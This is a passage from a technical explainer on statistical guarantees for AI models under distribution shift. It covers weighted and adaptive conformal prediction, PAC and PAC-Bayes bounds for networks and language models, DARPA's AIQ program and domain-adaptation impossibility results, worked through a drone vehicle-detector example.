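If night flights supply half of the images instead of a tenth, the 4-meter circle's coverage falls from 90% to 66%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct the threshold in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). They weight each image, as in importance sampling, by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the calibration data.

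The new threshold is the smallest score t for which

weight of calibration images scoring up to t / (weight of all calibration images + weight of the new image) ≥ 1 − α

With half the flights at night, each night image has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each day image has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold depends mainly on the 10 or so night images, and the whole sample carries about as much information as 36 equally weighted images. The correction restores only the average coverage across day and night. If the wider circle contained every vehicle by day, it could meet the target while containing only 80% of them at night.

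Separate thresholds for day and night would be better here. Reweighting is more useful for features such as altitude or brightness, which change gradually and don't divide naturally into groups. It requires weights, which developers might estimate from a flight plan or unlabeled deployment images, and it assumes the relationship between images and true answers hasn't changed.

Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, handle uncertain weights by setting a lower and an upper limit on each weight and calculating the widest range of predictions that any weights within those limits would produce. In their experiments, the ranges widened when the shift was stronger and narrowed as the sample grew. The method can handle uncertainty about how common night flights will be, but it can't handle snow, because a snowy image has zero probability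 in the calibration data, which makes both its weight and the threshold infinite.

### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

Some guarantees extend to a new condition if we can bound how often it will occur. The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under each. Coverage in deployment can fall below 1 − α by at most the distance between the calibration and deployment populations, just as the distance between a simulator and reality limited how far the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one.

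Suppose 20% of deployment images show snow and the rest are like the calibration images. The probability of snow rises from zero in calibration to 20% in deployment, and no event's probability changes by more than 20 points. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 90% minus 20 points, or 70%. A direct calculation gives a slightly higher bound of 72% in this example, because even if the detector misses every vehicle in snow, it still covers 90% of the other 80% of images. The general bound is lower because it allows for snow replacing only images on which the circle would have been right.

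A planner can do this calculation without any snowy photographs. It requires only an upper limit on the share of snowy images, perhaps from weather records, and reason to think that nothing else has changed. If the limit were 5%, calibrating for 95% coverage would still guarantee at least 90%. With 20% snow, no finite threshold can guarantee 90%, and in a deployment entirely over snow the bound guarantees no coverage.

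Robust conformal prediction can instead assume a limit on how much the errors grow. If snow adds at most 3 meters to any position error, a 7-meter circle keeps 90% coverage even when every flight is over snow. Developers can also combine the two assumptions. If up to 5% of images may be completely unlike the earlier ones and the errors on the rest grow by at most 2 meters, the developers take the 95th smallest of their 99 scores and add 2 meters.

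Rahaman and colleagues used a limit on error growth for their simulated car, and their comparison shows why the robust margin matters. When the car planned its whole route at the start, using a standard conformal margin from one fixed set of traffic data, it often broke its safety distance in the shifted environments. Generating new data for the current environment without the robust margin still left some violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the predicted regions missed too often, so coverage alone does not determine safety.

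For the drone, the difficulty is justifying the 3 meters, since the summer images contain no information about it. With enough labeled winter images to estimate the figure reliably, one could instead calibrate a separate winter threshold, which would probably be tighter. Robust margins are most useful when there are only a handful of winter images, or when there are good physical reasons for a limit.

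### Adjusting the margin during use

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès took a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method needs no advance knowledge of the shift, but it has to learn the true answer after each prediction. It treats the permitted error rate as a setting that changes over time:

next setting = current setting + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last output missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With an α of 10% and a γ of 0.05, each miss lowers the setting by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next circle, and each success raises it by half a point.

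The long-run error rate stays near 10% for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary chooses. If the setting falls below zero, the method outputs every possible answer, so it can't miss and the setting rises again. If the setting goes above 100%, the method outputs nothing, so it misses and the setting falls. Since the setting can never drift far, its rises after successes and falls after misses must nearly cancel out. With these numbers and a starting setting of 10%, the error rate over 1,000 cases is within 1.9 points of the target.

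That average can hide very poor performance. Suppose the drone enters snow, where every circle based on the 99 summer scores misses. After three misses, the setting drops below zero. The method then outputs "anywhere" nine times, uses its largest summer circle, misses, and repeats the cycle. It achieves its 90%, but every correct answer is "anywhere", which is useless. Rahaman and colleagues point out that an average over time also doesn't ensure safety at each moment.

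The method suits forecasts of movement better than target recognition because the forecasts can soon be checked against what happened. A car's prediction of where a pedestrian will be in one second can be checked a second later, but a drone's report of a truck in a snowy field may never be checked.

### Robots that change what they predict

When a robot uses a conformal margin to choose its path, the margin can cause a shift in the data. Suppose engineers record how pedestrians move around a car that keeps its distance, then calculate a smaller margin from those recordings and let the car drive closer. The pedestrians react to the closer car, so their new paths no longer come from the recorded population. If the engineers record them again and recalculate the margin, the car's path changes again.

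Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by changing the margin in steps. The car starts with a margin already known to be safe. The engineers record many runs and score each one by the largest gap, at any moment, between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. This gives one score per run, so the guarantee covers whole runs. They calculate a threshold q from the scores and add an allowance for the pedestrians' reaction to the next plan:

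next margin = q + β × change in the car's plan

β is a limit on how far other people's paths can move for each unit of change in the car's commands. The change in the plan depends in turn on the new margin. If q is below the current margin r, a margin that satisfies both conditions is

next margin = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ limits how much a 1-meter change in the margin can shift the others' paths, also in meters. In a simulation of one drone flying among five others, the starting margin was 8 meters, κ was 0.6 and the first recordings gave a q of about 1.31 meters. The formula reduced the margin to 3.82 meters, and after five updates it was about 1 meter.

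The simulated pedestrians stepped away from the car, but the program that predicted their paths was deliberately designed without this reaction. With a 90% target and 1,000 runs per update, the margin with the allowance settled at about 0.78 on the simulation's distance scale, and coverage stayed on target. Two planners that calibrated only once used a margin of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to nearly zero. Another planner recalibrated after every change but left out the allowance, and its coverage also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered when the margin stopped changing. These misses were not necessarily near collisions, because a pedestrian can also leave the predicted region by stepping away from the car.

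The drone simulation is weaker evidence that the allowance is necessary. All four methods avoided every collision, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones' training in collision avoidance. Their proof that the margin settles requires κ to be below one-third, so it doesn't apply to this simulation, although the margin did settle. The safety guarantee requires only that κ is below 1 and that the planner can find a path that respects the margin. Each update also has up to a 5% chance of producing a false guarantee, so 20 updates could produce one on average.

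Before deployment, engineers need a safe starting margin and a limit on how strongly others react. They can estimate that limit from data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Pedestrians on an icy road, for example, may react quite differently from those in the recordings.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the approach to teams of robots in work funded by a US Army research center. In one simulation, three light-lift and three heavy-lift drones carry a load together. The margin allows for the difference between the force a drone commands and the force it produces. Cherenson and Panagou give each type one score per mission, the largest force error among its three drones, because drones on the same mission affect each other.

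They ran 500 simulated missions in each of five rounds, with a target of 90% coverage for each drone type at 95% confidence. The final margin was 0.159 newtons for the light-lift drones, with 99.93% coverage, and 1.481 newtons for the heavy-lift drones, with 96.11% coverage. Coverage that far above the target suggests that smaller margins would have been enough. Coverage without a margin was 0%, but this comparison means little because any force error exceeds a margin of zero. The largest height error, averaged over the drones, fell from 10.5 to 7.7 centimeters, which is better evidence of practical benefit. The typical height error rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6 centimeters.

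Here the limit on the drones' reactions comes from equations instead of recordings. Cherenson and Panagou calculated that changing the margins by 1 newton could raise the worst force error by at most 0.106 newtons for the light-lift type and 0.324 newtons for the heavy-lift type. Those figures assume limits on motor inaccuracy. For a heavy-lift drone, they assume that the part of the error proportional to its own commanded force is at most 25% of that force. Ice on the rotors could push the error past that limit, and this would not show up in 2,500 simulated missions without ice.

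## PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds: error rates for new cases from the same source

Conformal prediction fixes how often the answers may be wrong and adjusts how wide they are. A PAC bound leaves the answers alone and limits how often they are wrong. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the bound has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

error rate on new draws ≤ error rate on the sample + margin

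"Approximately" allows the detector some errors, and "probably" allows for an unlucky sample.

### The margin for 1,000 images

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest margin. Take n independent values between 0 and 1, such as a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct report. Their average is unlikely to fall far below the true mean:

P(true mean − sample average ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives

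margin = √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

For 1,000 images and a δ of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The vehicle detector erred on 2.9% of its images, so with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most 6.8%.

The exact binomial calculation gave a limit of 3.9% for the same record, a margin of 1 point. (That both calculations produce the number 3.9 is a coincidence.) Hoeffding's margin is wider because it has to hold for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where samples vary most. Both results are PAC bounds, so an ordinary held-out test reported with its confidence limit already provides one, without any theory of neural networks. The bound requires only that the testers draw the images independently from the population and that nobody uses those images to build or choose the detector.

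Hoeffding's inequality is useful in practice because it allows each value to be a fraction. If the 1,000 images came from 50 flights, testers could use the share of errors on each flight as one value. With 50 values, the margin is 17 percentage points, so the limit is about 20%. The earlier calculation for clustered images gave about 6%, but it relied on an estimate of how strongly errors on the same flight are correlated. The labeled Swedish frames came from only five flights, and with five values the margin would be 55 percentage points.

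### The price of choosing a model

Suppose the developers train 100 detectors, run them all on the same 1,000 images and keep the one with the fewest errors. The winner probably owes part of its score to luck. Each detector has up to a 5% chance of a false bound, and with 100 of them, at least one false bound is quite likely. The remedy is to allow each of M candidates a failure probability of only δ/M, so that the total is still at most δ. The margin becomes

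√[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With 100 candidates this is 6.2 points, and with a million it is 9.2. The penalty grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of M. It also applies when developers reuse the same test set, which is a good reason for the Pentagon's rule that developers never see the independent test set.

Training is the same kind of choice, but among far more options. A network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^320,000,000 possible settings, and the training algorithm uses the training images to pick one. Even with a million training images, the formula gives a margin of more than 1,000 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

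Classical theory also has subtler measures of a model family's size, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way. But *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that neural networks are often flexible enough to fit training data with random labels. A network that has memorized random labels makes no training errors but is useless on new images, and a bound that treats every model in the family alike must hold for that network too.

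### Weights instead of a count

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the penalty for each model depends on the weight researchers give it before looking at the data. These weights add up to 1 and are called the prior, P. The bound for a model h is allowed to fail with probability δ × P(h), and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln M in the formula, so a larger prior weight means a smaller penalty.

A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for any prior that doesn't depend on the sample, and a badly chosen prior only makes the margin wide. Nobody therefore has to believe the prior, whereas the conservative Bayesian method for test records needed a prior belief that someone could justify.

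The general version also lets training produce a distribution over models, Q, instead of a single model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

average error on new draws ≤ average error on the sample + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n)}

Both averages are over models drawn at random from Q, n is the number of training cases, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is false. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q, and it measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. If P covers a million models evenly and Q covers 1,000 of them evenly, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. If Q contains only one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. Spreading Q over many models helps with neural networks because many parameter settings often work about equally well.

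Prompts are a manageable example, since many users adapt a language model only by writing instructions for it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that there are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous when data are scarce. Suppose a team picks a prompt of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) by its score on 1,000 questions. If all sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens have equal weight, the margin is 33 points. If the weights instead come from a language model, which gives more weight to sensible sentences, the chosen prompt might have a weight of e^(−60), and the margin would fall to 18 points.

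### Short descriptions of large networks

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the modern results back to Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 searched for the Q that minimized a PAC-Bayes bound. They obtained an informative bound for a network with many more parameters than training examples. The bound applied to a randomized network, which draws its parameters from Q, not to one with fixed parameters.

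Most later work bases each model's weight on the length of its shortest known description. If a file of L bits is enough to reconstruct the model, its weight is 2^(−L) and the penalty term ln(1/P(h)) is L × ln 2. With a million training images, keeping the margin below 50 points requires a file of at most about 90 kilobytes. The 10-million-parameter network takes up 40 megabytes, so researchers have to compress it heavily without spoiling its accuracy.

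*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first informative bounds of this type for networks of practical size, though it called them "far from tight". It gives the example of a hypothetical network with 90% accuracy on its training photographs and 70% on new ones. If this network were trained on 1.2 million photographs and compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size the researchers had achieved, the formula above would give a margin of about 27 points, not much more than the true gap of 20. By 2022 a better compression method had lowered the bound on one ImageNet classifier's error rate to 40.9%.

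### What the language-model bounds cover

A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token. Its loss is log₂(1/p) bits for the token that actually comes next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

Lotfi and colleagues produced the first informative bounds for such models in 2023. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the researchers used whole documents as the independent cases. The bounded quantity is the expected loss per token on a new document from the source that supplied the training documents, a large collection of web pages. A loss can be infinite if p is zero, so they mixed a little random guessing into every prediction. They then trained versions of GPT-2 in which only a small set of numbers could vary,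 to keep the descriptions short:

| 124-million-parameter model | Bound, bits per token | Measured on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Most compressible training method | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The better model has the worse bound. A loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 20 tokens, while 12.12 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 4,500. The model with the informative bound often wrote ungrammatical text.

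*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) obtains bounds for models that people use by treating each token as a case. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty for a long description is much smaller. The paper proves that a version of LLaMA2-7B compressed to 2 bits per parameter has an expected loss of at most 4.28 bits per token and picks the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the error bound is 58.3%. The larger model fits the text better, but by the formula its description adds about 20 percentage points to the error bound, compared with about 6 for the smaller model.

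The new bound also applies to a different quantity. Every context in the sampled text stays fixed, and only the next token after each one is redrawn from the source. The bound therefore covers other ways those passages might have continued, but not new passages. For the detector, this would be like a claim about the same 1,000 photographs with the correct label for each redrawn.

That is still more than a claim about memorization, since most passages could continue in many ways. The researchers also estimated this quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 came in only four sizes, and a correlation across models doesn't limit any one model's error. The restriction to contexts in the sample matters less in antibody design. Biologists there start from known sequences and use a model to choose which parts to change, so those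 contexts can be the ones that matter in use.

### Better compression, tighter bounds

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same quantity with a sharper inequality. Its largest penalty is

C × ln V

where V is the vocabulary size and C is roughly the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens. They give an example with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. The penalties add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), on top of a training loss of about 2. Random guessing would cost about 11.

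In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter description of a model by recording how it learned instead of its final parameters. A "student" model proposes lists of text batches using a random number generator that anyone can rerun. A "teacher" trained on real text picks one batch from each list, and the student trains on it. The description consists only of each chosen batch's position in its list, because anyone with those positions, the starting model and the generator's settings can rebuild the student. The closer the student already is to the teacher, the fewer bits each choice takes.

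For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this takes about 1 bit per parameter, compared with 4 for the best earlier method. The largest penalty falls from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. The bound also improves as models grow, because the description grows more slowly than the training data. If this trend continues, the gap between training loss and the bounded loss will shrink toward zero.

The result certifies only the student, so an organization that deployed the teacher would have no bound for it. Even a gap of zero would apply only to the average loss over text like the training text. If the student did no better than random guessing on one token in 100, its average loss would rise by at most about 0.1 nats. Those tokens could easily include text on a rare but important subject.

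### Bounds on correct answers

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the average share of correct answers a model gives on new problems from the same source as its training problems. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it further on problems whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

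They took the original model as given, so the description had to cover only what the new training changed. They first trained a large update, then used it to teach a version with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. With 450,000 training problems, a 500-byte update adds about 6 points to the margin. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compact model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

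The theorem assumes that the original model doesn't depend on the sampled problems. Many of these problems came from public collections, so the model's developers may have already trained it on them, which would violate the assumption. A buyer would need records of the original training data to check.

A fresh test would also give a tighter result. With 4,096 problems that weren't used in training, Hoeffding's margin is 1.9 points. Zhu and colleagues show that the compression penalty disappears when labeled problems from elsewhere are available for a test, which leaves essentially the same calculation as for a held-out test. Bounds computed from training data are most useful for explaining why large models don't simply memorize, or for situations where cases are so scarce that developers want to train on all of them.

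### Whole environments as the sample

Cases are often scarce in robotics, where one case may be an entire building or forest. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply PAC-Bayes to a robot's control policy by treating each environment as one draw. The cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. For N training environments, the bound is

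average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)}

Here Q is a distribution over policies. The training method looks for the Q that minimizes the right-hand side, so it balances performance in the known environments against distance from the prior. Suppose a drone trains in 1,000 simulated forests, crashes in 10% of them, and ends with a divergence of 5 from the prior. With 95% confidence, its average crash rate in new forests will be at most 18%.

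Majumdar, Farid and Sonar tested the approach in simulation on obstacle avoidance and on grasping with a neural network. They also flew a small commercial drone, the Parrot Swing, through different arrangements of obstacles. The flights are evidence that such policies can work outside a simulator. But a bound calculated from simulated environments applies to real rooms only if the simulator matches them.

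The bound applies only if the new environments come from the same source as the old ones. If the vehicle detector's developers sampled regions and seasons at random from everywhere the drone would fly, some of the samples would include snow, and the bound would cover new snowy regions as part of the average. It would not cover winter if they sampled only summer landscapes, even 10,000 of them.

### DARPA's AI Quantified

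DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) program has a more ambitious goal. It aims to find out whether mathematics, combined with better ways to measure and model AI systems, can provide "guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities". Researchers have to predict a model's results on specific problems from its results on others. They also have to predict how well it handles whole classes of problems and combinations of those classes. For what DARPA calls natural classes, they have to work out which model design will suit a given set of problems. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

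The target for specific problems is a prediction within 5% of the test value. DARPA suggests checking this by holding out some problems and predicting the results on them. Problems held out at random from a collection are new draws, so standard PAC methods apply. The other two levels are harder because there is no agreed way to sample from "logical reasoning".

DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) reports the view of the program's manager, Patrick Shafto, that there's no reason to expect a model to give the same answers even when questions are simply reworded, and that guarantees about generalization require mathematics. Some of that mathematics already exists. Suppose a program writes ten rewordings of each of 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and testers mark a question as failed if the model gets any version wrong. If 50 questions fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 8.9%,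 at 95% confidence, on the failure rate for new questions drawn from the same source and reworded by the same program. The bound doesn't extend to rewordings typed by an analyst, because nothing in the calculation relates them to the program's.

The AIQ-funded requential coding study gives a mathematically guaranteed bound on average next-token loss for very large models. The bound doesn't establish that a model answers consistently, because two wordings of a question could have similar losses and lead to opposite answers.

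A second AIQ-funded study comes closer to the program's goal of predicting results on tasks that a model hasn't attempted. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare stored responses from many models, two models at a time, giving more weight to responses to similar questions. They use these comparisons to place the models on a kind of map, then predict a model's score on a task from other models' scores and the models' positions on the map.

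In one collection of 93 models and 18 tasks, predictions of a model's scores on tasks it had not attempted were off by an average of 10 points out of 100. In another, with 45 models and 16 tasks, the average error was 7 points. Combining the method with others and giving each model eight questions per task reduced the errors to about 7 and 5 points. These predictions are useful to anyone who can't run every benchmark.

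The tasks were new only to the model whose performance was being predicted. The method needs other models' scores on the same task, so it can't predict performance on a task that no model has tried. Its theorems guarantee that, with enough reference models, it does at least as well as an earlier method, but they don't bound the error of any particular prediction. They also assume that the models are independent draws from one source. A new type of model might not come from that source, and then the theorems wouldn't apply to it.

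Another DARPA-funded team, which includes Andrew Gordon Wilson, a coauthor of the requential coding study, plans to use a form of smoothing to keep a model's outputs stable when users reword a prompt. The team also plans to study what makes models succeed on tasks outside their training. The University of Maryland's announcement, *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, describes these plans but reports no results.

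AIQ also funds a test of its own theories. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to compare the researchers' predictions with the behavior of full-scale models, including on difficult problems outside the original domain, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, lists the contract as starting in May 2025 and initially ending on November 9, 2026, with a possible extension to May 2028.

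Such comparisons could support a guarantee about the theories themselves, treating each task as one case. If a theory's predictions were within 5 points on all of 59 randomly drawn tasks, we could be 95% confident, by the calculation for a clean record, that they are that accurate on at least 95% of tasks from the same source. Kitware plans to make some of its problems hard on purpose. This is a good way to find a theory's mistakes, but these tasks are not a random sample of the work a military user will bring.

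## What can be proved when deployment data come from a different source

A user's tasks, like a drone's winter images, usually come from a different population than the test cases, so a PAC bound doesn't apply to them directly. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, studies what people can still prove. In the usual setup, developers have labeled images from the old population and unlabeled images from the new one. This is often realistic, because a drone can film a snowy valley in an hour, but finding out where the vehicles were takes much longer.

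### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. It concerns a class of models, such as every possible setting of one network's parameters. For any model in the class,

new error ≤ old error + divergence + λ

The old error is the model's error rate on the old population, which a held-out test can bound.

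The divergence measures how well models in the class can be used to distinguish the two populations. Any two models disagree with each other on some fraction of the old images and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair in the class. It requires no labels, because it compares models only with each other.

λ is the smallest sum of any one model's error rates on the old and new populations, so it is small only if a single model does well on both.

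Suppose the vehicle detector errs on 2.9% of snowless images. Among all pairs of models, the largest change in disagreement is from 4% of snowless images to 14% of snowy ones, so the divergence is 10 points. The best single model errs on 1% of snowless images and 3% of snowy ones, so λ, the sum of the two, is 4 points. The detector's error rate in snow is then at most 2.9 + 10 + 4 = 16.9%.

The bound holds because the detector can be wrong on a snowy image only if the best single model is also wrong or the two disagree. The best model is wrong on 3% of snowy images. On snowless images, the two disagree at most 2.9% + 1% = 3.9% of the time, because at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. In snow, the disagreement rate can rise by at most the divergence, 10 percentage points, to 13.9%. The detector's error rate in snow is therefore at most 3% + 13.9% = 16.9%.

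### Why the bound rarely gives a useful number

A divergence of 10 points is optimistic for a deep network. A flexible enough class of detectors contains two that agree on every snowless image and disagree on every snowy one. That pair raises the divergence to 100 points, which makes the bound useless.

A class of simpler models has a smaller divergence, but it may contain no model that does well in both conditions, which makes λ large. In the extreme case, the class contains only the detector itself. No two models can disagree, so the divergence is zero, and λ is the detector's own old error plus its new error:

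new error ≤ 2.9% + 0 + (2.9% + new error)

This is true of any detector and gives no information about snow.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds a further margin. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with linear models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The models used 1,600 words and word pairs, and each type of product had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabeled reviews. By the paper's formula, the margin for 5,000 reviews is about 970 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take nearly 100 million reviews for each type of product.

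The researchers therefore used the theory as a guide to which product types were similar. They trained a classifier to tell reviews of two types apart. The better the classifier did, the more errors a sentiment model tended to make when trained on one type and tested on the other. Developers could try the same with summer and winter images, as an easy-to-compute warning sign. It wouldn't provide a bound, because a trained classifier gives only a lower limit on the divergence and the theorem needs an upper one.

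λ can't be estimated from unlabeled data. Suppose a fifth of the images in both summer and winter show a smooth pale mound, and every model in the class labels a given mound the same way in either season. All the summer mounds are gravel. If the winter mounds are gravel too, λ can be zero. If they are parked cars, every model gets each mound wrong in one season or the other, so λ is at least 20 points. The images are the same in both cases, and so is the divergence.

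Developers could estimate λ if they had labels for the winter images, but they would hardly need it. The detector's errors in the two seasons add up to at least λ, so a labeled sample good enough to show from those errors that λ is small would also measure the winter error directly. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they treated λ as negligible in their experiment on reviews.

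### Two worlds with the same data

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, in general, no algorithm can do without even one of these terms. A simplified version of its construction describes each image by a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Old images have odd numbers, new images have even ones, and every old image is labeled "no vehicle". The class consists of cutoffs, which report a vehicle whenever the number is below some value.

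In one world, the new images contain no vehicles, like the images the developers already have. In the other, every new image contains one. The developers have the same data in both worlds, so any algorithm gives the same answers in both. If it reports a vehicle on 30% of the new images, it is wrong on 30% in the first world and 70% in the second. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher, however much more data of the same kind the developers collect.

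The divergence here is only 0.2 points, because two cutoffs disagree only on the numbers between them, and any run of consecutive numbers contains nearly the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones. Both worlds also satisfy the common assumption of covariate shift, because no image occurs in both populations, so no image's correct answer can change between them. The worlds differ in λ, which is zero in the first and 100 points in the second.

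A small λ isn't enough either if the divergence is large. Suppose the class contains one detector that is always right if snowy mounds are cars, and another that is always right if they are gravel. Then λ is zero in either case, but we can't tell from the snowless images which detector to use.

Reweighting old data to resemble the new can also backfire. Suppose old images have brightness values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those below 70 or above 90 contain vehicles. If a classifier reports a vehicle whenever brightness is below a cutoff, the best cutoff for the old data is 70, which is wrong on the 10% of images above 90. Now suppose all the new images are above 90. If they contain vehicles, the old cutoff is wrong on all of them, and reweighting fixes every error by moving the cutoff to 100. But if they contain no vehicles, the same move makes a classifier that was always right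 on the new images always wrong. The unlabeled images are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which cutoff is right.

A changed mix is easier, provided that correct answers stay the same. Suppose every image is at least C times as probable in the old population as in the new. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the bound

new error ≤ old error / C

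If night flights grow from a tenth of the images to half, C is 0.2, and the detector's error rate rises from 2.9% to at most 14.5%. Using the separate day and night rates gave 10.5%. For snow, C is zero, so there is no bound.

Learning can be impractical even when C is one-half. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small class of models contains a perfect one for the new population. In the version Ben-David presents, the number of samples required in the worst case is roughly the square root of the number of possible inputs. For full-size color images, that number has more than 7 million digits.

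Real images are probably easier than this worst case, since similar photographs usually have the same correct answer. If that holds often enough, an algorithm can label a new image by copying the label of the most similar old one. But the guarantee improves very slowly with more data. For images of only 128 pixels, like those in the runway study, halving the main term in the error bound would take 2^129 times as many labeled examples.

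### Letting the model abstain

These impossibility results assume that the model must answer every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let it abstain. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses labeled old images and unlabeled new ones:

1. Train a model on the old images.
2. Look for another model in the class that agrees with it on all the old images but disagrees on many of the new ones.
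3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no model in the class disagrees on more than a small share, ε, of the new images that remain.

The argument assumes that the class contains a model that is correct on both populations. This perfect model agrees with the trained one on all the old images. If the trained model were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new images, the perfect model would disagree with it on those images, and the search would not have stopped.

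Let v be the class's VC dimension and n the number of images from each population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model gives wrong answers on at most 2ε of new images and abstains on at most ε of old ones, where

ε = √[8v ln(2n)/n] + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

If v is 10, δ is 5% and there are a million images from each population, ε is 3.4%. For a network with a v of 10 million, reducing ε to 5% would take about 900 billion images from each population.

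The guarantee holds for any new population, including one of snowy images, but it doesn't limit how often the model abstains on that population. In the example with a v of 10, if 20% of new images show snow and the rest are unchanged, the model abstains on at most 23.4% of all new images. If every new image shows snow, it may abstain on all of them. A deep network probably would, because the class would contain models that agree on every old image and disagree on every snowy one.

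A perfect model is unlikely in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best model errs on 2% of each population, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 5% on new cases while also abstaining on fewer than 5% of old ones.

They also tested a simplified version of the idea on handwritten letters. The training data were lowercase. Half of one test set was capitals, and half of the other was near copies of a few letters that the model had misclassified. SelectiveNet, an existing method for abstaining, had an error rate of 0.8% with the capitals but 77% with the near copies. It decides whether to abstain on each image separately, so it can't detect a suspicious cluster. The simplified algorithm examines the new images as a group, and it achieved low error rates on both test sets while rarely abstaining on ordinary letters.

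Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the model with the fewest errors in a class, which is computationally infeasible for many classes. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for several kinds of model, including rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", by assuming that the old data follow a known, well-behaved distribution. Their algorithm also works with imperfect models, but its guarantee weakens as their error grows. If the algorithm may abstain on 5% of old cases, the error bound for new cases rises by 4 percentage points when the best models err on 0.1% of old cases, and by 40 points when they err on 1%. The bound also includes the error on new cases of the model that does best on old and new cases combined, which can't be determined from unlabeled data.

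### Certifying a whole population or refusing

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a simpler choice. Their algorithms examine the unlabeled new data and either accept, with a model for the whole new population, or reject. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- If the algorithm accepts, the model's error on the new population is at most a constant times λ, plus ε.
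- If the old and new inputs come from the same population, the algorithm accepts.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could satisfy the first by always rejecting. But it still allows rejection after any change, however harmless.

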